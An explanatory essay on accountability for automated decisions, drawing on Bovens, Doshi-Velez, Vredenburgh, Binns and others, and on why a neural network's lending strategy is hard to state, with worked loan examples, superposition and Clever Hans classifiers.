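# Accountability in automated decision-making, and whether neural networks can account for their decisions

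## What does it mean for a decision-maker to be accountable?

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to somebody who may question it, judge it and attach consequences to it. Most of the theory was developed for ministers, officials and public agencies. Lawyers and computer scientists have since applied it to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or largely settles decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Software can largely settle a decision that a person signs off, because that person may have little but its output to go on. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) therefore count a decision as automated even when a person makes it based wholly or partly on information the software supplies.

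Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and the applicant, or decision-subject, asks why. The clerk who passes on the refusal did not make the decision and may know nothing about it. The bank bought its scoring software from a vendor, whose engineers never saw the application. Perhaps nobody at either firm can follow in detail how the program produced the score. Who owes the applicant an answer depends on what owing an answer involves.

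### Actor and forum

Many writers on algorithms start from the definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). Bovens wanted to establish whether the European Union suffered from accountability deficits, but found the word too vague to measure because it had become a term of praise, roughly a synonym for good government. He returned to a meaning closer to the word's origin in book-keeping (in 1085 William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they possessed) and defined accountability narrowly, as a relation between two parties.

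The actor, who owes the account, may be a person or an organisation. The forum, which receives it, may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum need not be the actor's employer or principal. Courts call agencies to account, for example, without having delegated anything to them. The actor must have a formal or informal obligation to come forward, and must explain and justify its conduct to that forum in particular, so a press release to the general public is not enough. The forum must be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It may then pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

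Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. A bank that refuses a loan can explain the decision by telling the applicant that missed payments count heavily in the score. To justify it, the bank would have to argue that missed payments predict default and that lending on that basis is fair.

Theorists disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Sanctions need only be possible, so a forum that hears a good account and does nothing has still held the actor to account. He prefers the word "consequences", which can include bad publicity, to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anybody yet often obtain redress, and because a forum may also reward.

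For public bodies he distinguishes at least five kinds of accountability by the forum involved. The right-hand column below adds an illustration from lending.

| Kind | Forums that Bovens names | A question such a forum might raise about a lending system |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Elected representatives, parties, voters, media | Should the government let banks decide this way? |
| Legal | Courts | Did this refusal break a law against discrimination? |
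| Administrative | Auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen, supervisory authorities | Does the bank test the system and keep proper records? |
| Professional | Peers, professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | Did the engineers follow accepted practice? |
| Social | Interest groups, charities, clients, the public | Whom does the bank turn away, and why? |

These forums want different information and apply different criteria, so an account that satisfies an auditor may be useless to the applicant. They also differ in their power to judge or sanction. Social forums often have none, so Bovens leaves open whether they are full accountability mechanisms. A refused applicant with no court or regulator to turn to is in a similar position.

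Sometimes so many people contributed to a decision that outsiders, including the forum, cannot tell who did what. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation, its head, any member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate, but legal and administrative forums often choose the organisation, which spares them from having to identify the individuals responsible. The loan applicant can likewise turn to the bank without knowing which engineer chose which setting.

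### The definition applied to algorithms

Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, gathered 242 articles from 2008 to 2018 and organised the 93 core ones around five points taken from Bovens: the actor, the forum, the relation between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. Algorithmic accountability is the same relation applied to an algorithmic system, with more actors and a longer process to account for. Wieringa separates the people who decide on a system and its specification from those who develop it and those who use it. Each may owe an account of their own part, to different forums and at different stages, from first planning to maintenance. Reading the code will not reveal who decided that the bank needed the system, who decided what rate of wrong refusals was acceptable, or what their reasons were.

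*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives a more compact definition, in which the forum must be able to request information from an agent about its actions, discuss that information with the agent, and sanction the agent. Kun finds all three powers in Magna Carta (1215), which provided for the barons of England to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could take a complaint to the king or his chief justice and claim redress, backed by the threat of force. By this test, a bank that sends each refused applicant a list of reasons, but gives them no one to discuss the decision with and faces no sanction from a regulator, meets only one of the three conditions. Kun notes that writers on accountable AI tend to concentrate on the request and the response, and often leave out the discussion. The short definition does not include justification, but Kun's longer sequence of steps does,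 and it ends with changes to the system, since the purpose of reviewing past actions is to improve future ones.

The bank might deny that it owes anybody an explanation. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, objects that Bovens describes relations that are already established, in which both sides accept the duty. A president who rejects all calls for an explanation remains accountable; otherwise nobody could defy accountability. Johnson therefore treats accountability as a social practice, which forums can help to create by making demands that are at first ignored. On this view, the rules for algorithms are still forming, and the applicant's complaint helps to shape them.

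### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Transparency means making information available, which does not by itself make a decision-maker accountable. A bank that publishes its scoring code on a website is transparent, but nobody has yet questioned it, and perhaps nobody can impose consequences on it. Wieringa describes transparency as passive, an invitation to look for oneself, whereas accountability obliges the actor to tell the forum how the system works and why. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom* that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience that can understand the material and engage with it.

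Responsibility is harder to separate from accountability, partly because French, German, Japanese and several other languages have no exact equivalent for the English distinction, as Bovens notes. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) describes a scheme, used in the charts firms draw up to divide work, in which several people may be responsible for carrying out a task but only one is accountable and must answer for it. At the bank, the analysts who set the cut-off score are responsible for it, while the head of lending is accountable because he or she must defend it to the regulator.

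Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or duty to pay. A bank may have to compensate an applicant for an error in its records even if nobody asked it to explain itself. A minister who resigns after hostile questions in parliament has answered for a policy without being liable for anything. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* treats accountability, responsibility and liability as related but distinct.

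### Accountable for a system, or an accountable system

The actors in Bovens's article are people and organisations. When software makes the decision, two claims become easy to confuse. The first is that an organisation is accountable for a system, as when a bank must answer for what its scoring software does. The second is that the system is itself accountable, which would make the software the actor. On its campaign page *What is algorithmic accountability?*, the A+ Alliance calls for both the system and the organisation behind it to be answerable. Kun also shifts between the two claims. The chapter treats an AI that decides who gets a loan as the agent, but when Kun describes how accountability would work, the forum questions a "responsible party", such as the developer.

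The claim about organisations has wide support. Kroll, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, says that the creators, operators and controllers of computer systems can and must answer for the outcomes. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, says in a statement Johnson cites that institutions should be responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even where a detailed explanation of the results is not feasible. If that is right, the bank is responsible for its software's decisions even if it does not understand how the software made them.

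The claim about systems is much more doubtful. Wieringa suggests in passing that, because accountability runs back along the line of delegation and officials now delegate to software, it would make sense to start holding the software accountable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that answering to a forum is instead an institutional status, like being a company director. Institutions confer it on those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences, and it is seriously doubtful whether a machine can face consequences. A computer scientist they interviewed compared AI to a dog that bites, where the victim sues the owner. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) take a halfway position in *Follow the Norm*. They treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose generated reasons auditors can examine as if they were an account, but they present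 this as a method and do not suggest that the system is a moral agent.

The dog comparison settles who should be sued, but it does not cover the bank's duty to explain the refusal, since nobody expects an owner to give the dog's reasons for biting. The reasons for the refusal may be found only in the software, so the bank can be required to give an explanation it does not have.

### Neural networks and language models

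The difficulty is greatest where the software is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that a person wrote. A network that scores loan applicants, for example, takes in numbers such as income, debts and missed payments. Each of many small units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*, giving the output *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next, and the last unit produces a score, such as an estimated probability of default. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. A training program then runs through past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. At each step it measures the error *L* between the scores and the actual outcomes, works out how *L* would change if each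 weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces *L*, using the rule *w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size. After many repetitions the scores fit the records fairly well, although nobody has decided how much a missed payment should count.

A language model is also a neural network, and training sets its weights by the same kind of adjustment. Its input is text, split into fragments called tokens, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again to build up sentences. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then usually train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its answers. The scoring network returns only a number, so any explanation of it has to come from outside. A bank could instead give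 a language model an applicant's file, ask for a decision and then for the reasons, and get a fluent paragraph back, but that paragraph may not describe what produced the decision.

### From explaining conduct to explaining a strategy

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the score was 540 and the minimum is 600. This accurately reports the outcome but gives a forum almost nothing to question. To judge the refusal, a forum would want to know which facts counted and in which direction, what the bank was trying to achieve by counting them, and whether another applicant with the same facts would get the same decision. The answers describe a strategy, which is the general way a decision-maker turns the facts of a case into a decision, including its aim. A human loan officer might say that she lends when an applicant's income is at least twice the repayments, and makes exceptions for long-standing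 customers. Nobody would ask her for a record of her brain activity. The network's weights and arithmetic are like that record. They carry out the strategy, but the forum might learn nothing from a complete printout of them.

Bovens does not take this step from conduct to strategy, which is an inference from the duty to explain. A forum may also want to know about more than the model's strategy. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the fault often lies outside the model, in an organisation's purpose in using it or in poor assumptions behind its design, and that explanations of models tend to leave the work of understanding and challenging decisions to the people subject to them. Still, if the complaint is that a decision rested on bad grounds, it is hard to see how the bank could justify those grounds without being able to state them.

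There is no standard definition of how much of this accountability requires. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) shows how much the choice of definition can matter by tracing three failures in a fatal crash in Arizona. A self-driving Uber test car misread a pedestrian, its safety driver was distracted, and its emergency braking was off. Uber is accountable under one definition and the driver under another, and neither definition is formally mistaken. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, makes standards of conduct a separate element, without which there is no accountability relation. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg, whose definition Kacianka and Pretschner set beside Bovens's, counts only sanctions for failing to inform or explain as part of accountability. Under his definition, a bank that candidly explained an unfair lending strategy would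 have done all that accountability requires, and any penalty for the unfairness would not be part of accountability. Under Bovens's definition, the forum would still have to give its judgment.

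## What must an explanation of a decision contain?

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the asker's purpose and helps the asker act in a more informed way. By this standard, a bank that tells a refused applicant only that the algorithm's output was "no" has given a reason but not an explanation, like a parent who tells a child they cannot have another sweet "because I said so". The right answer therefore depends on who is asking. If someone asks why a car is red, a physics teacher may talk about wavelengths of light, while the owner may say that the dealer had no other colour.

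### Four kinds of account

The bank could give a forum four kinds of information about a refusal. Suppose the applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 20 (in thousands), and the bank's software approves anybody whose income exceeds their debts by at least 25.

| Kind of account | What the bank might say | What a forum still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding facts | Your income was too low. With an income of 45 we would have approved you. | How the bank treats other applicants |
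| Strategy | To keep defaults down, we lend only if income exceeds debts by at least 25. | Whether that is a fair or sensible way to lend |
| Mechanism | Here are the weights and the arithmetic that produced your score. | What rule the numbers amount to |
| Justification | People with a smaller margin default more often, and it is fair to lend on that basis. | Whether the software really follows the rule |

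Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, borrows a similar division from Creel, another philosopher. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that connect inputs to outputs, which is roughly the strategy without its aim. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code produces its results, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program processed a particular case. The last two concern the mechanism, and a forum can have functional transparency without either.

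Müller (2025) says in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask why a credit card company turned them down often want a justification. Müller expects that justification from the people who use the software, not from the software itself.

### Explaining a single decision

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that the law mostly asks human decision-makers for the facts that decided the outcome, and that AI systems can mostly supply them. The group, which includes lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, defines an explanation as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion. They accept that a system can also be explained by its general rules, as a recipe explains how to bake a cake, but they argue that people who ask about a decision generally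 want the reasons for that outcome.

An explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input determined or influenced the result. To do so, it must answer at least one of these questions:

1. **What were the main factors?** The answer might confirm that a court considered a child's interests in a custody case, or that a prosecutor ignored race.
2. **Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?** This helps where a decision-maker may use a fact for some purposes but not for others, as with race in American college admissions when they wrote.
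3. **Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different-looking cases come out alike?** A bank may rely on income, but it should not rely on income heavily for one applicant and lightly for another in much the same position.

Explanations take time and effort, so people don't demand them for every decision. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society expects an explanation under three conditions. First, the decision must have affected somebody else. An investor may owe an explanation for losing a client's money, but not for losing his own. Second, it must be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, usually because somebody can compensate the victim or decide better next time. A casino has no reason to make a roulette winner explain the bet, because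 it could do nothing with the answer. Third, there must be some reason to suspect a mistake.

Finally, there must be some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon puts off an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a lender never checks the applicant's credit report. The result may look wrong, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. The decision-maker may also have a motive to behave badly, so society may want company directors to explain themselves even when nothing seems wrong. All three conditions come in degrees, and strong grounds for suspicion can justify demanding an explanation even for a minor harm.

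A refused loan easily meets the first two conditions. The requirement of suspicion is harder to meet, because an applicant may need to know something about how the bank decided before they can suspect that it decided wrongly.

American law loosely follows the same pattern. A plaintiff must show an injury that a court can redress, and must usually produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer. There are many exceptions. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel jurors to say why they believed a witness. The maker of a badly designed product may have to pay damages whatever its reasons for the design. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute this variety to social norms, costs and some historical accident. They find much more consistency in what a required explanation must contain, namely whether and how certain factors affected the outcome.

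### Testing an explanation against the system

They argue that software can provide that kind of explanation without anyone tracing the flow of bits through it. An examiner can change the inputs and see what happens to the output. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, the examiner could resubmit the application with only the race changed and check whether the result changes. This does not require the bank to reveal trade secrets about how its software works.

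The group makes this precise by treating the explanation as a separate program. Let *f* be the decision system and *x* the facts of the case, so that *f*(*x*) is the decision. The explanation program supplies a rule *e*ₓ that a person can read. The rule is faithful at *x* if

*e*ₓ(*x*′) = *f*(*x*′) for *x*′ = *x*, and for every *x*′ that differs only slightly from *x*.

The rule must give the same answer as the system in the applicant's own case and in very similar cases. Because the rule also covers similar cases, an applicant who is told that low income decided the matter can expect a higher income to change the result. The rule need not hold for very different cases, so another applicant may get a different rule. Anyone who can run both the rule and the system can count how often they disagree. A regulator could therefore require faithful explanations for a certain proportion of decisions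 and let the system use more complicated logic for the rest.

People can understand a rule only if they understand its terms, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect this to be the main technical difficulty. A hospital system may take in tens of thousands of variables, while a doctor would speak of sepsis. Engineers can train a system to translate its inputs into such terms if they have labelled examples and know beforehand which terms a forum will ask about. In a lawsuit, the relevant terms may emerge only after the system has been trained. If a bank has never recorded its applicants' ages, it cannot check whether shopping habits served as a stand-in for age. The group would therefore let developers collect sensitive information only for testing.

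People and machines have different strengths as explainers. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can usually supply them later if the patient sues, but people are notoriously inaccurate about their past reasons, and social pressure can affect what they decide and say. A machine records its decisions only if its designers build it to, and they must choose in advance what terms its explanations will use. With a full record, however, an examiner can reproduce the decision exactly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that machines feel no social pressure, so they do not need the protection from questioning that juries have. This is less clear for language models, which developers train partly on people's ratings of their answers.

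The group concludes that legally adequate explanation is mostly feasible, though sometimes burdensome. It recommends that, for now, AI systems should explain their decisions wherever the law would require a person to do so. It would not require an explanation from a toaster that detects when bread is ready, for example. Where explanation would reduce accuracy too much, the group would sometimes accept statistics about a system's results instead, or a mathematical proof in the rare cases where the task can be fully formalised.

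### Two strategies with the same explanation

The loan example shows how much this kind of explanation can leave undetermined. The bank's rule, strategy A, is to approve applicants whose income minus debts is at least 25. Under strategy B, the bank would ignore debts and approve anyone with an income of at least 45.

| Facts | Income minus debts | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant: income 40, debts 20 | 20 | Refuse | Refuse |
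| The applicant with an income of 45 | 25 | Approve | Approve |
| The applicant after paying off 5 of debt | 25 | Approve | Refuse |
| Someone else: income 50, debts 40 | 10 | Refuse | Approve |

Under either strategy, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 45. This counts as an explanation because it answers one of the three questions. But the applicant still cannot tell whether to pay off some debt, which would secure the loan under A but make no difference under B, and a regulator cannot tell whether the bank lends to people whose debts are nearly as large as their incomes.

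The statement may mislead the applicant even about income. Suppose they find a job that pays 45 but must borrow 5 for a car to get there. Their debts are now 25, so B approves them but A still refuses. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such explanations assume one fact can change while everything else stays the same. In their example, a lender considers income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more restarts their length of employment and may be refused again. One who waits for a raise may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated, because they will have been employed longer by then.

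Whether the formal test would catch the problem depends on how large a change counts as slight. Suppose the bank uses A but offers "approve if income is at least 45" as its explanation. If the examiner varies income and debts by no more than 2 each, the system and the rule both refuse every time, so the rule passes, but "refuse everybody" would pass too. If the examiner varies each figure by up to 5, the bank's rule fails, because the system approves the applicant with debts of 15 and the rule does not.

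Even a rule that passes this wider test may not be the bank's strategy. The bank might instead use a strategy C, which follows A for people with debts below 30 and B for everyone else. For cases within 5 of the applicant's figures, A and C give the same decisions, so "approve if income minus debts is at least 25" is a faithful explanation of both. But the person with an income of 50 and debts of 40 gets a loan under C and not under A. The examiner could discover this by testing cases further away, but would then be investigating how the bank treats applicants in general.

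Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such simplified rules to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for much everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Such approximations are useful to people who know where they stop working, but a refused applicant does not know this. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, warn that people tend to take the reasons for one decision as a general rule. The applicant might well tell a friend with an income of 50 and debts of 40 that the bank only requires an income of 45.

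Doshi-Velez and colleagues set out to match what the law already requires of people, which mostly concerns single decisions, so none of this refutes them on their own terms. Their question about pairs of cases can also reveal more than their other two. A regulator who asked why the bank treats two particular applicants as it does would soon see the difference between A and B. But the regulator would have to think of the right pair, and the bank can give an adequate explanation, by their definition, without answering that question.

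### Stating the strategy and defending it

Several writers hold that a bank owes people an explanation of its strategy and reasons for thinking the strategy acceptable. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, begins with a refused loan and argues that the bank should explain how its system works and why the system is appropriate. The bank might say where its data came from, how often the system wrongly approves or wrongly refuses loans, and why it set the approval threshold where it did.

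The applicant might not accept these reasons, whether the bank appeals to the past success of machine learning or, in Binns's more fanciful case, to divine providence. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, one customer with unusual views could object to even the most accurate and ethical system.

Binns looks for a solution in public reason, an idea that John Rawls and other political philosophers developed. It requires people who impose rules on others to justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Even if the Pope could speak directly with God, a state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. A bank would likewise have to defend its lending by common standards of evidence and fairness. The same restriction applies to complaints. If landlords used to favour tenants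 of one religion and a new scoring system stops doing so, those tenants cannot demand their old advantage back.

One objection is that anti-discrimination law and similar rules already impose such principles. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee everything a system might do, and that having to account for a particular system forces its owner to spell out its goals and their limits. Another objection is that some systems are too opaque to justify. Binns thinks this problem is exaggerated, but adds that if a bank can say only that a neural network produced the decision, its justification may fail by default. In some cases a system's goal matters more than its workings. For example, it may be more important to know whether a search engine favours popular, authentic or new results than exactly how it finds them. A bank could state its goal without understanding its network, but would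 then struggle to show that the network serves that goal in an acceptable way.

Public reason does not settle which principles people share, and Binns expects people to keep debating this. Reasonable people could defend A because heavy debts make default more likely, or B because a lender cannot always verify debts. Binns's argument would not determine which one the bank should use, but the bank would have to say which it uses before anyone could assess its reasons.

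Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation on different grounds. People have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules they live under, adjust their behaviour to them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. This interest is strongest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate its schoolteachers. Teachers who lost their jobs because of it could find nobody to tell them why, so they could not dispute the rating or learn from it.

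Vredenburgh says institutions owe people two kinds of explanation to protect this interest. A rule-based normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or to how an official applied it. A rule-based causal explanation states the rule and what people can generally do to satisfy it. A bank that used A would have to say that it looks for a margin of 25, why the margin matters, and what tends to increase it, but it would not have to reconstruct every detail of one refusal.

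Vredenburgh considers whether evidence of wrongdoing would be enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh observes that most people do not have a father who is a lawyer, and would not see what was wrong with using the test unless the employer had to say why it thought the score was relevant.

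Knowing the general rule a system follows can be enough to correct a mistake in an individual case. An Australian government system identified supposed welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their annual income evenly across the year. It sent false debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigns had publicised the method, recipients could challenge the notices without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

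Such explanations are hard to make accurate, understandable and affordable at the same time. Vredenburgh would have institutions describe their rules at a high level and provide free experts, like caseworkers in welfare offices, to help people use the descriptions. For very complex software, engineers can build a simpler program that imitates it and check how often the two agree. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and prefer models that people can interpret directly, even if these are somewhat less accurate. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems cannot be summarized accurately. She would rule them out where they impose serious harms or decide entitlements and people have no chance to learn how to comply. Where they distribute benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations.

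Other philosophers reject the right itself. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks the explanations people want for moral reasons may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes instead.

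Selbst and Barocas raise a problem that would remain even if the bank disclosed its whole strategy. They call a rule inscrutable if it is too complex for people to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but cannot make sense of it. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could easily state a hiring rule based on this finding, but if nobody knows why the pattern exists, it is hard to judge whether the rule is fair.

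People usually rely on intuition to judge a rule that has been described to them. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Anyone who knew a little about the two illnesses could see that something was wrong. The asthma patients in the data had done better because they had gone to hospital sooner and received faster treatment. Selbst and Barocas say that if the model had given the same significance to skin cancer, even an expert might not have known how to interpret it.

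People can also use intuition to come up with a plausible story for almost anything. Other researchers found that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether the picture contained snow. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered this result but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They had to look it up, and concluded that the opposite finding would have seemed just as convincing.

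They therefore want developers to document the reasons for the rules, including the goals they chose, the constraints they faced and the options they rejected. One lender might predict defaults to avoid bad loans, while another might use the same predictions to find vulnerable people and charge them as much as possible. Someone who saw only the predictions could not tell the two lenders apart. These records would reveal the lender's purpose and show whether the developers had taken care, but they might not make the browser rule any easier to understand.

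### What a person seeking redress needs

On one view, an applicant seeking redress from the bank needs only the facts that decided their own case, not an account of the bank's wider strategy. If the applicant's race made the difference, the bank acted improperly whatever the rest of its strategy, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that the law requires no further information. If the bank relied on a wrong figure, it should correct the figure and decide again. Otherwise, the applicant needs to know what to change before reapplying. These answers are easier to produce than a full account of the strategy and give applicants less help in gaming the system.

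Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose giving people counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. These are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result in future. Selbst and Barocas think most of the value lies in helping people get a better result. They note that Wachter and her co-authors concede that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably have to understand the logic behind it. Selbst and Barocas also object that advice on how to do better takes the rules for granted and shifts responsibility for a bad result from the system's designers to the person affected.

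The case for giving only the deciding facts is strongest when the law has already settled which facts may count. It is weaker for simple errors than one might expect. Suppose the bank's records say that the applicant owes 20, when the true figure is 10. Under A, the bank refused the loan because of this error, since the applicant's real margin is 30, but under B the error made no difference. The statement about an income of 45 does not mention debts, so the applicant has no reason to check them. To expose the error, the bank would have to disclose every fact that counted, which would already reveal part of its strategy.

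Lenders also have some choice in which facts they name. They can give the factors that weighed most heavily against the applicant (the "principal reasons" that American credit law requires) or the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. With the second approach, an applicant with a terrible payment record and a slightly low income might hear only about the income, if a small raise would have been enough. Barocas and colleagues worry that a business will make this choice in its own interest.

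The applicant could get round this by also asking whether it would help to pay off 5 of debt, or whether the bank would lend to someone with an income of 50 and debts of 40. Either answer would distinguish A from B, and the second would also distinguish A from C. But as Barocas and colleagues point out, a business that answers enough questions of this kind eventually risks giving away the model it wanted to keep secret.

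## Why is a neural network's strategy hard to state?

A bank that uses a neural network to approve loans may be unable to say whether the network follows strategy A (approve if income minus debts is at least 25) or strategy B (approve if income is at least 45), even though the bank owns the software and can read every number in it. This difficulty has several causes, and removing one can leave the others.

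### Nobody wrote the rule down

Anyone who can read the code of conventional lending software can find the rule it follows, but a neural network's strategy is a by-product of training.

A network with only two units shows how a simple rule can disappear from view. Write *a* for income minus debts minus 25, so that strategy A approves whenever *a* is at least 0. Both units use the common function max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first unit gives income a weight of 1, debts a weight of −1, and adds a constant of −25, so its output is max(0, *a*). The second unit has the same numbers with the signs reversed, so its output is max(0, −*a*). The network subtracts the second output from the first:

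score = max(0, *a*) − max(0, −*a*)

The bank approves anybody whose score is at least 0.

| Applicant | *a* | First unit | Second unit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debts 20 | −5 | 0 | 5 | −5 | Refuse |
| Income 45, debts 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve |
| Income 60, debts 20 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | Approve |

The score always equals *a*, so this network follows strategy A exactly, but neither unit looks like strategy A. The second unit gives 0 for everyone who qualifies and a larger number the further an applicant falls short, so an inspector who looked at it alone might think it detects people in financial trouble. Even if the bank gave the applicant all eight weights and constants, someone would still have to do the algebra to find the rule.

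Different weights can also produce the same rule. If the bank multiplied the first unit's three numbers by 10 and then divided its output by 10, every score would stay the same. Two banks with identical lending rules could therefore produce printouts that look nothing alike.

With more units and more facts, the algebra rarely simplifies this much. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a mortgage lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that included every fact and weight would just be a copy of the network. Naming only the top two facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy also argues that because no method can shorten every possible message without losing information, some decisions must lack an explanation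 that is both fully accurate and simpler than the model.

That argument shows only that some networks have no shorter description. The two-unit network has one, and a real lender's network might too. A regulator may also accept a slightly inaccurate rule.

### Units that respond to several things at once

Many networks now have billions of weights, which makes them slow to inspect. An inspector could still make progress if each unit stood for one thing, such as missed payments or a recent house move, but a unit often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units.

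Researchers at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated this in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Two units output a pair of numbers, which one can plot as a point on a sheet of paper, and each feature corresponds to a direction from the centre. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart. This triangle is one of the arrangements that appeared in the networks.

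Suppose the three directions represent a missed payment, a recent move and self-employment. A later layer reads a feature back by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction and treating negative results as 0. If each feature has the value 1 when present, the readings are as follows.

| Features present | Reading for missed payment | Reading for recent move | Reading for self-employment |
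|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment and recent move | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly. If two occur together, each is recovered at half its size, and if all three do, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together, which is also when superposition appears in the toy networks. But neither unit represents a single feature. If the direction for a missed payment lies along the first unit's axis, that unit responds to all three features and the second unit responds to two. A regulator who wanted to know whether a network used race could not simply look for a unit that represents race.

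The Anthropic researchers thought it very unclear how far their results would carry over to real networks. Theorists have since asked how many units a layer needs for its features to be readable. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the number of units must grow nearly as the square of the number of active features, so twice as many active features need almost four times as many units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. An inspector who looked only for directions could miss part of what a network with such features represents.

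### Good scores from a bad strategy

Test results alone may not show the bank which strategy the network learned, because accuracy measures only whether the network's answers match the records. If every past applicant had debts of exactly 20, strategies A and B would agree about all of them, and the network's accuracy would be the same whichever one it had learned.

Researchers call a model that succeeds in such an unintended way a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face.

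The best-known example in machine learning comes from a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network already trained on a larger and more varied collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher-vector model.

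The researchers then computed heatmaps of the pixels that had contributed most to each answer. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older Fisher-vector model's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers removed it, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from car to horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

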